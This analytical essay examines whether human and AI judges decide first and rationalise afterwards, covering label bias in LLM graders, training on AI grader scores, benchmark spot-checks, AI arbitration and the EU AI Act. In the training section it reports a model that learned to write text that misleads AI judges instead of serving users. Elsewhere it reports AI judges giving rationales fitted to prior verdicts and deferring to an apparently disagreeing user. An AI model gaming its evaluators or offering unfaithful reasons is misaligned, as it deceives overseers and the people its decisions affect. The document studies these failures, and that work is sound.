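In one case, a poor man taking his wife to the hospital to give birth hit someone with his motorcycle, and the victim spent 56 days in the hospital. According to Liu, the law required full compensation, which the man could not easily afford. Some judges ruled first and explained their ruling on the next page, while others had to write their reasons before ruling. Fourteen of the 44 judges who ruled first (32%) chose full compensation, compared with 24 of the 37 who wrote reasons first (65%). The difference is 33 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 54.

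The judges who wrote their reasons first were also less confident in their rulings (56% versus 69%). Liu takes this as a sign that the others had talked themselves into a decision they had already made. The reasons-first judges may instead have been less confident because ruling against a sympathetic man felt less comfortable.

A second experiment tested an irrelevant cue. Three men robbed a woman and fled on a motorcycle. She chased them in her car and hit the motorcycle, and one of them later died. The 145 judges had to decide whether this was lawful self-defense or manslaughter. Half of them also learned that the woman was an official and that the stolen money was a bribe, which a separate trial would deal with. The dissertation gives these average sentences in years:

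| Procedure | Bribe mentioned | Bribe not mentioned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide directly | 2.04 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
| Write reasons first | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Wait at least a minute first | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

Writing reasons appears to have removed most of the bribe's effect. But each group had only about 25 judges, and the reduction was significant only at the 10% level. Conviction rates didn't differ significantly under any of the procedures.

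Liu also gave the judges a theft case in which the thief either did or did not have a recent conviction, which is a legal ground for a longer sentence. The conviction added about a year to the sentence under all three procedures, so writing reasons did not make judges ignore facts in general.

Waiting a minute worked about as well as writing, so the benefit may have come from thinking for longer, regardless of what the judges wrote. An AI judge can't benefit in the same way, because a pause doesn't help a language model, and filler dots didn't help the model Lanham and colleagues tested either.

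*Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018), the published version, adds an experiment on delegation. Judges who had someone else write their reasons, as many judges do with law clerks, showed more bias. Some AI systems divide the work similarly, with one model scoring and another explaining the score. Liu didn't test such systems, but the result is a reason to be wary of them.

In the motorcycle case, following the rule meant setting sympathy aside, and some people would call the more lenient ruling fairer. Katz and Zamir studied this kind of conflict in four preregistered experiments published in 2025. They tested whether having to give reasons makes people less willing to depart from a legal rule when it seems unfair in a particular case. They also tested whether a precedent that bends a rule in a hard case affects a later easy case, whether a precedent that applies the rule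 in an easy case affects a later hard one, and whether giving reasons changes either effect.

Katz and Zamir's *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared people, including judges, with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. Requiring reasons affected people's decisions but had little effect on the models'. The models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide on the basis of justice.

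This may partly be a ceiling effect. If a model already applies the rule nearly every time, giving reasons can't make it apply the rule much more often. But the school can't assume that requiring reasons will change how its grader decides just because it changes how people decide.

### Fixed criteria and locked evidence

Fixing the criteria in advance stops a judge from choosing criteria to suit a winner it has already picked. In Uhlmann and Cohen's hiring study, this step removed the discrimination.

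How much a rubric (a written list of criteria) helps an AI judge depends on the task. When Jayarao and colleagues had their 4-billion-parameter judge assess the safety of answers, a detailed rubric raised its accuracy from 84% to 95%, compared with 88% for reasoning without a rubric. The rubrics specified what a proper refusal contains and penalized refusing harmless requests. On reasoning problems, a rubric added only about 1.5 percentage points, far less than the reasoning mode did. A rubric seems most useful when the right verdict depends on a policy that someone can write down.

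*Faithful or Fabricated?* compares naming criteria with a stricter method. Five small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Zephyr 7B, compared pairs of summaries under three protocols:

- **Plain.** The judge gives a verdict and a brief explanation.
- **Criteria-guided.** The prompt also tells the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.
- **Evidence-locked.** The judge first writes notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that support them, and gives no verdict. It then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only those notes, and adds up the scores.

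In most of the experiments, the same language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they differed little in quality. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. The researchers showed each judge the pairs with no labels (blind) and with one summary labeled as a language model's and the other as an older program's ("true" labels). They also swapped those labels (flipped) or used a credible but uninformative badge instead (placebo). In a fifth condition, the judge gave a verdict under flipped labels, then saw the "true" labels and could revise it. The researchers also padded one summary with redundant text. The table gives the range across the five judges.

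| | Plain | Criteria-guided | Evidence-locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties with no labels | 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Ties with "true" labels | 0% | 8–22% | 83–93% |
| Verdicts changed after the labels were revealed | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift towards the padded summary (percentage points) | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |
| Explanations that fit the padding | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |

Each plain judge chose the summary labeled as a language model's 75% to 100% of the time with the "true" labels, but split its verdicts roughly evenly between the two summaries when the labels were hidden. Hiding the labels did not make the explanations more trustworthy. The plain judges never called a tie, although the prompt allowed it, so they explained why one summary was better in thousands of comparisons where people would mostly have seen no difference.

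The criteria-guided judges usually recognized ties when there were no labels, but seldom when there were. They also did worse than the plain judges when one summary was padded. Perhaps they counted the padding as completeness, although conciseness was also a criterion.

### How far to trust the comparison

The padding result looks more dramatic in the researchers' main measure, which is 0.90 to 0.97 for the criteria-guided judges and 0.35 to 0.70 for the plain ones. This measure divides the movement towards the favored outcome by the total increase in all outcomes that became more common, so it shows the direction of the movement but not its size. With "true" labels, the evidence-locked Qwen judge moved 1 percentage point towards the label and 0.3 points away from it, which gives 1/1.3, or 0.77. The plain Qwen judge moved 29 points towards the label and none away, which gives 1.00. A shift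 of 0.1 points towards the label would also give 1.00 if no other outcome became more common.

The paper reports no confidence intervals. With 1,000 comparisons per condition, sampling error on a rate of 80% is only about 2.5 points either way, so it can't explain the gap between 80% and 22%. It matters more for the padding shifts, where the ranges for the plain and criteria-guided judges overlap. The researchers also didn't run a control in which they asked for a second verdict without changing the labels, and some judges may revise a verdict simply because they are asked again.

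The results for flipped labels are ambiguous because "summary 1" could mean either the same text as before or whichever text had the language-model label. The plain judges again chose it 75% to 100% of the time, which means they ignored the swap under the first reading and followed the labels under the second. The paper's formula is based on the first reading, but parts of its discussion are based on the second. The high revision rates fit the second better, because a judge that ignored labels would have little reason to change its verdict when they were corrected.

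The evidence-locked judges' verdicts were stable partly because so many were ties. A judge that called every pair a tie would never revise a verdict. Under flipped labels, the evidence-locked Llama judge picked a winner in only 83 of 1,000 comparisons, and it later revised about 50 of its 1,000 verdicts (5%). If all the revisions were among the 83, it revised 60% of the verdicts that picked a winner. Ties were mostly right for these summaries, but a school also needs a grader that can pick a winner when one essay is better. The paper reports that judges nearly always preferred a language model's summary to an older program's, but doesn't specify which protocol those judges used.

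A more basic problem is that the paper's criteria-guided prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation and doesn't ask for notes. It differs from the plain prompt by little more than a sentence naming the four criteria. If the researchers used the prompt as printed in the paper, those judges gave their verdicts before writing any reasoning. The poor results would then be evidence against merely naming criteria, but they wouldn't show that reasoning through criteria before deciding does harm.

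This also makes it unclear why the evidence-locked protocol did better. Only those judges wrote anything before their verdicts, and they also had to quote passages, score each criterion separately and add up the scores. Any of these could explain the improvement, and the study didn't test them one at a time.

### Notes chosen to suit a verdict

The evidence-locked prompt tells the judge to score "using only" its notes, but it still contains the document, both summaries and their labels, so the judge could base its scores on those instead. To enforce the rule, the school could have the grader write its notes, then score in a new conversation that contains the notes and the scoring scheme but not the essays or labels. The essays could then affect the verdict only through the notes.

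The notes could still be one-sided. For the earlier essay with a single source, the grader could write that the essay "cites only one source" or that its source "supports its main claim". Both are true, but they would lead to different scores. Like the listener in the coin example, the scorer wouldn't know how the grader had picked what to report, and without the essays it couldn't look for what the notes left out.

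Fixed weights have a similar gap. Suppose the notes earn the first essay 5 for structure and 2 for evidence, and the second essay 3 and 5. With equal weights, the second essay wins 8 to 7. A grader that could choose its own weights might double the weight of structure, and the first essay would win 12 to 11. Fixing the weights rules this out, but more generous notes could raise the first essay's evidence score from 2 to 4, letting it win 9 to 8. Court judges have similar freedom. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) reports that Chinese judges influenced by facts outside the law used a range of legal techniques to justify their rulings. Closing off one technique might therefore just lead to another.

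The school can make one-sided notes less likely by hiding the labels before the grader starts writing. It can also have the grader write notes on each essay in a separate conversation, so there is no rival essay to favor. The grader may then miss differences that only a direct comparison would reveal. Its general impression of an essay can also still affect what it writes about each part, just as the students' dislike of the cold teacher affected how they judged his accent.

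Specific questions leave less room for conclusion-first reasoning. "How many sources does the essay cite, and does each one support the claim attached to it?" has an answer that a teacher can check, unlike "How strong is the evidence?" But a list of questions will miss any merit or flaw that its author didn't think of.

To find out whether a cue affects the notes, the school can plant a misquotation in 50 essays and have the grader write notes on each essay twice, once with an "expert" label and once with a "student" label. Suppose the notes mention the misquotation in 45 essays when they are labeled "student" but only 30 when they are labeled "expert", a larger difference than reruns produce. A separate scorer that relies on these notes would then pass the bias on. Replacing the notes with an argument for the other essay would change the scorer's verdict, as it should in a judge that uses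 its reasons, but the label would still have helped decide the winner.

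## What the findings mean for training, benchmarks and courts

A biased verdict on two essays affects two students. Such verdicts can do more harm when developers train models on them, benchmarks add up thousands of them to rank models, or arbitrators sign them.

### Training on a grader's verdicts

In a common form of training, a model writes several answers to the same request and an AI grader scores each one. The training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely. It uses only the scores, not any rationale the grader wrote.

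Suppose a developer trains a writing model this way, and the grader adds two points for a confident tone but never mentions tone in its reasons. The model writes four drafts:

| Draft | Quality | Bonus for tone | Score | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 8 | More likely |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 | Less likely |
| C | 7 | 0 | 7 | No change |
| D | 5 | 2 | 7 | No change |

The average score is 7, so training encourages draft A because of its tone and does nothing for draft C, which is the best. Scores for quality alone would have encouraged C and discouraged D. The developer would see no sign of this in the rationales, which mention only structure and evidence. The bias also does more harm in training than in ordinary grading. Only some students write in the grader's preferred tone, and they do so by chance, but a model in training produces many thousands of variations, and training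 reinforces whichever ones score well.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring is safer. They used one large model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the standard of good judgment and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, some with reasoning and some without. They then used those judges to train chat models.

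The chat models trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got nearly perfect scores from those judges, while their scores from the standard judge fell. Using a larger judge only delayed this. The models trained with the best reasoning judges kept getting higher scores from the standard judge too. But the researchers read more than 100 outputs from one of these models and found that it had learned to write text that misleads AI judges instead of doing what the user asked. Its outputs also misled GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, where this small model beat the comparison model in about 90% of creative writing tasks.

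Testing the judges beforehand would not have revealed the problem. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the standard judge, a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8 and a reasoning judge with 4 billion scored 85.9, yet the non-reasoning judge gave much worse results in training. Giving it a rubric raised its agreement to 89.7 but did not prevent the failure. A fixed test uses answers that nobody has optimized to score well with the judge, so it is a poor guide to what happens when a model is optimized to do so.

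Liu and colleagues did not test whether the judges' reasoning produced their scores. It probably had some effect, since judges trained to reason for about 980 tokens gave better results than those trained to reason for about 40. But the chat models learned to mislead the reasoning judges too. A developer therefore needs people to read the trained model's answers, because a trick in an answer may mislead a judge even when its reasoning did produce the score.

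### Spot-checking a benchmark

People who run a benchmark cannot read every verdict, so they may read a few dozen rationales and trust the scores if the reasons look sound. This check can miss a bias large enough to determine the ranking.

Suppose a judge compares models X and Y on 1,000 questions. Each model is clearly better on 200, and the other 600 are near ties. An unbiased judge would split the near ties evenly, for a result of 500 to 500. A judge biased toward long answers might give 360 of the 600 to Y, the wordier model, so Y wins 560 to 440. Someone who reads 50 of the judge's rationales may find a fair case for the winner in every one. As with Frank's drunk-driving rulings, the bias is visible only when someone looks across cases. That reader would learn more by changing the lengths of some answers and running the judge again.

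A fluent argument can also make a wrong answer look right. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had AI judges mark answers right or wrong, first from the answer alone and then with the reasoning of the model that wrote it. One answer gave 1958 as the year Toyota came to the United States. In its reasoning, the model had mentioned 1957, the correct year, but dismissed it as less commonly accepted.

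The table covers 500 factual questions. Qwen3-8B, the answering model, got only 23% of them right. The published figures give mistakes as a share of all answers, and the table converts them to shares of the wrong answers and of the right answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without and with reasoning | Right answers rejected, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50%, 86% | 16%, 4% |
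| GPT-4o | 30%, 29% | 11%, 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45%, 23% | 9%, 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29%, 8% | 9%, 44% |

The weakest of these judges accepted many more wrong answers when shown the reasoning. The stronger ones used it to catch errors, but with it Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rejected nearly half of the right answers. When DeepSeek-V3.1 had written the reasoning, even the strong judges accepted more wrong answers than they did with no reasoning.

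Overall accuracy can hide this. On 500 grade-school math problems, 94% of the answers were right. Seeing the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge from 75% to 95%, but it accepted nearly every answer, including 26 of the 30 wrong ones, up from 12 without the reasoning.

Tu and colleagues then inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning to make it less fluent. Nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer, and false statements made the effect stronger. So the judges were responding partly to how smoothly the reasoning read. The reasoning was written by the model under test, and the study did not include human readers. But a person who spot-checks an AI judge's rationale without working out the answer is in much the same position as these judges.

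### What legal reasons are for

Courts give reasons partly so that a higher court can check the ruling. Reasons that the judge came up with after deciding still largely serve this purpose, because an appeal court can spot a misread statute whatever led the judge to cite it. They serve it less well where the judge has discretion, for example over how much remorse should reduce a sentence. Appeal courts often defer to the trial judge's weighing of such factors, but that deference is unjustified if the judge never did the weighing the opinion describes.

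Reasons also guide people in later cases. Even if a human judge chose a reason to fit a verdict already reached, that reason can come to decide later cases, because other judges may read the opinion and follow it. An AI judge starts each new conversation without its earlier opinions. Its stated reason helps a lawyer predict the next verdict only if that reason reflects what drives the model's verdicts, or if someone adds the earlier opinion to the prompt and the model follows it.

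The third purpose is respect for the parties, who are entitled to a hearing and to a decision that answers their arguments. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, point out that a decision-maker who reached a conclusion before hearing one side cannot give a fair hearing. Hutcheson heard both sides before his hunches came, so each had a chance to persuade him. A judge who settles the verdict before reading the briefs denies the parties that chance, however carefully the opinion discusses their arguments.

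### Whether arguments change the verdict

Suttle and Lillis tested whether arguments can change AI judges' decisions, and whether they do so too easily. They used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for each side. Twenty judge set-ups then received the facts and one argument per side, always written by two different models, and decided who should win.

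The measure is |m₁ − m₂| / 2n, where m₁ and m₂ are the number of wins for each of two advocates in n trials. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, the result is 50/200, or 0.25, out of a maximum of 0.5. A judge whose verdicts never depended on the advocate would score about 0, since each advocate argued both sides of each case.

Every judge was persuadable to some degree. The better advocate typically won 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge, and the strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to 91% of trials. Judges could produce these figures by recognizing better legal points or by falling for better writing. There is some evidence that content matters. When a model argued against itself, the version that had seen a summary of the real lawyers' arguments won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. Human opinion was an unreliable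 standard, because two law graduates agreed on which argument was more persuasive in only 100 of 180 pairs.

Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. The 11% figure, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, may be mostly noise. With no arguments, that model gave its usual answer only 92% of the time, so two identical runs would disagree in roughly 8% to 15% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time without arguments but changed 18% of its verdicts when the order was reversed, so order clearly affected it.

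A judge can change its decision for reasons other than the argument it receives. In another test, a judge first decided from the facts alone and then received an argument for the losing side. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, switched in 11% of cases when the argument came in a new conversation and in 55% when the conversation also included its earlier decision. The argument was the same, so much of the difference looks like deference to a user who seems to disagree. Suttle and Lillis also noticed that a judge occasionally named a winner that contradicted its written reasoning, but they did not count how often.

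### Good reasons and real influences

A well-reasoned opinion may be only weak evidence that the verdict is right. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each case, the model wrote a legal assessment and predicted whether the Court had found a violation. Three law students compared its assessments with the Court's own in 22 cases.

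A prompt that set out the proper legal steps raised the students' rating of how fully the model covered them from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5, but it did not improve the model's predictions. They were right in 77% of cases, compared with 82% under a simpler prompt, a difference of one case. Always answering "violation" would also have been right in 77% of cases. Assessments with right predictions had an average rating of 4.27, and those with wrong predictions 4.20. With so few cases and most ratings near the top of the scale, the study could easily have missed a modest link between ratings and accuracy.

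In a case about printouts sent to a prisoner in Turkey, the model wrote that the facts strongly supported finding the interference unlawful. Under the Court's test, that finding would have settled the case in the prisoner's favor, but the model went on to the next step. Its citations, the easiest part to check, all referred to paragraphs that existed in the facts.

The model also used an average of 1,700 to 3,500 reasoning tokens per case, which OpenAI charges for but does not show. Raina and colleagues compare this hidden reasoning to a court's private deliberations, and warn that the reasons given in a fluent assessment may not be the ones that produced the decision. They also had three AI judges rate the assessments. The AI judges agreed with each other more than the students did, but their ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). A benchmark that relies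 on agreement among AI judges could therefore be measuring a preference they share.

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, found nearly the opposite problem. They trained a classifier to predict violations in the same court's cases, then used two techniques to extract the text that had most influenced its predictions. Such extracts are often called rationales, although nobody wrote them as reasons. One technique did well on the usual tests of faithfulness, which check whether the prediction holds when the classifier sees only the extracted text and weakens when that text is removed. But a legal expert judged its extracts neither supportive nor sufficient in seven of ten cases, and the other technique's in nine. Many extracts were fragments such as "stated that, based".

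The expert found passages picked by another lawyer far more convincing. But that lawyer knew the Court had found a violation and looked for facts to support that finding, so the convincing reasons were conclusion-first by design. This evidence comes from one expert and ten cases, but it illustrates why legal quality and causal influence need separate tests. A lawyer's approval cannot show which text influenced a model's decision, and the text that did may be useless as a justification.

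### AI in arbitration

Arbitration is a private process in which the parties to a dispute agree to accept a decision from someone other than a court. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit provider, made an AI arbitrator available for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. According to AAA-ICDR (2025), the parties opt in and check the AI's understanding of their submissions, and a human arbitrator then reviews the outcome, revises it if necessary and issues the award. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reported in February that the tool still handled only these disputes and had been trained on arbitrators' reasoning from more than 1,500 cases.

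Letting the parties check the summaries protects them, because they can catch a missed argument before the AI drafts anything. This check doesn't show that the argument influenced the draft. AAA-ICDR also promises "explainable recommendations", but the AI could write these to fit an outcome it had already chosen.

A fluent draft may also make its outcome seem right to the human reviewer. Reviewers could guard against this by writing down a provisional decision before reading the draft.

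The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it more than those who don't. This may be partly because people who already trust AI are more likely to use it.

Arbitrators can also use AI without any such procedure. In Québec, an arbitrator dismissed a care provider's claim for about $1.2 million because it came too late. The Quebec Superior Court annulled the award in April 2026 (*Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*). According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), an AI tool had invented every legal citation in the award. The court accepted that AI may assist an arbitrator but held that it must not drive the decision.

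The court annulled the award because of how the arbitrator had produced it. Québec courts may not annul an award for legal errors, so bad reasons alone would not have been enough. The law firm Gowling WLG notes that the court even thought the 90-day time limit behind the outcome was valid.

The invented citations revealed this arbitrator's overreliance on AI. In *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, Simson (2026) asks how anyone could detect overreliance without such obvious signs. The award itself often won't help, because an arbitrator who decides after the hearing and has AI write up the reasons may produce the same text as one who lets the AI decide. Saved prompts and drafts would be better evidence, if arbitrators had to keep them.

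### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) gives people a right to an explanation when an organization bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include evaluating students' learning and helping courts or arbitrators apply the law to facts.

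Forwarding the AI's rationale may not satisfy this duty, because a student who received the grader's four paragraphs wouldn't know whether a teacher had reviewed the verdict or copied it. But Article 86 does not expressly require anyone to show that the stated reasons caused the AI's output, so an organization could describe the system's role accurately and still pass on a rationale fitted to the conclusion.

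Under the Act as passed in 2024, this right was to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems. For uses such as grading and courts, the postponement would last until December 2027 at the latest. Organizations therefore need to check which timetable is in force.

### Whether a reason must have moved the decision

Some people think consistent verdicts with checkable reasons are enough. Namazov and colleagues cite Elena Esposito's argument that decisions need explaining, not the internal processes of machines. The Québec judgment similarly quotes Canada's Supreme Court as saying that courts reviewing an award on public policy grounds should look more at its outcome than at the accuracy of its reasons. Human judges also deliberate in private, and experiments suggest their opinions leave out real influences. On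 this view, it would be unfair to demand more of a model, especially one as consistent as GPT-5 was in Posner and Saran's car accident case.

Others think a judge's stated reasons must have helped to decide the case. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which Eric Posner described this requirement as one obstacle to replacing human judges. AI systems produce plausible legal arguments, Posner said, but "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". If the argument was fitted to a decision already made, the losing party may have had no chance of winning with a better one. Showing that an AI judge is consistent does not resolve this objection, because a judge that always favors the first brief is also consistent.

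Which view is more convincing depends on the question. The Québec care provider's notice came about 1,000 days after the final refusal, and the limit was 90 days. Anyone can check that, so it matters little how an arbitrator first came to think the claim was late. But in the appeals that Suttle and Lillis used, competent judges had written respectable opinions on both sides, so a losing party cannot learn why the other side won by checking the reasons. Parties in such cases have a stronger claim to a judge whom their arguments could have persuaded.

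For close calls, Posner would rather have a human "flip the coin so we can argue about it". A human's stated reasons may be no more faithful than an AI's, but a human can take responsibility for the choice. A tribunal using an AI judge could instead run the case with the briefs in each order before issuing a decision, and send it to a human if the winner changed.
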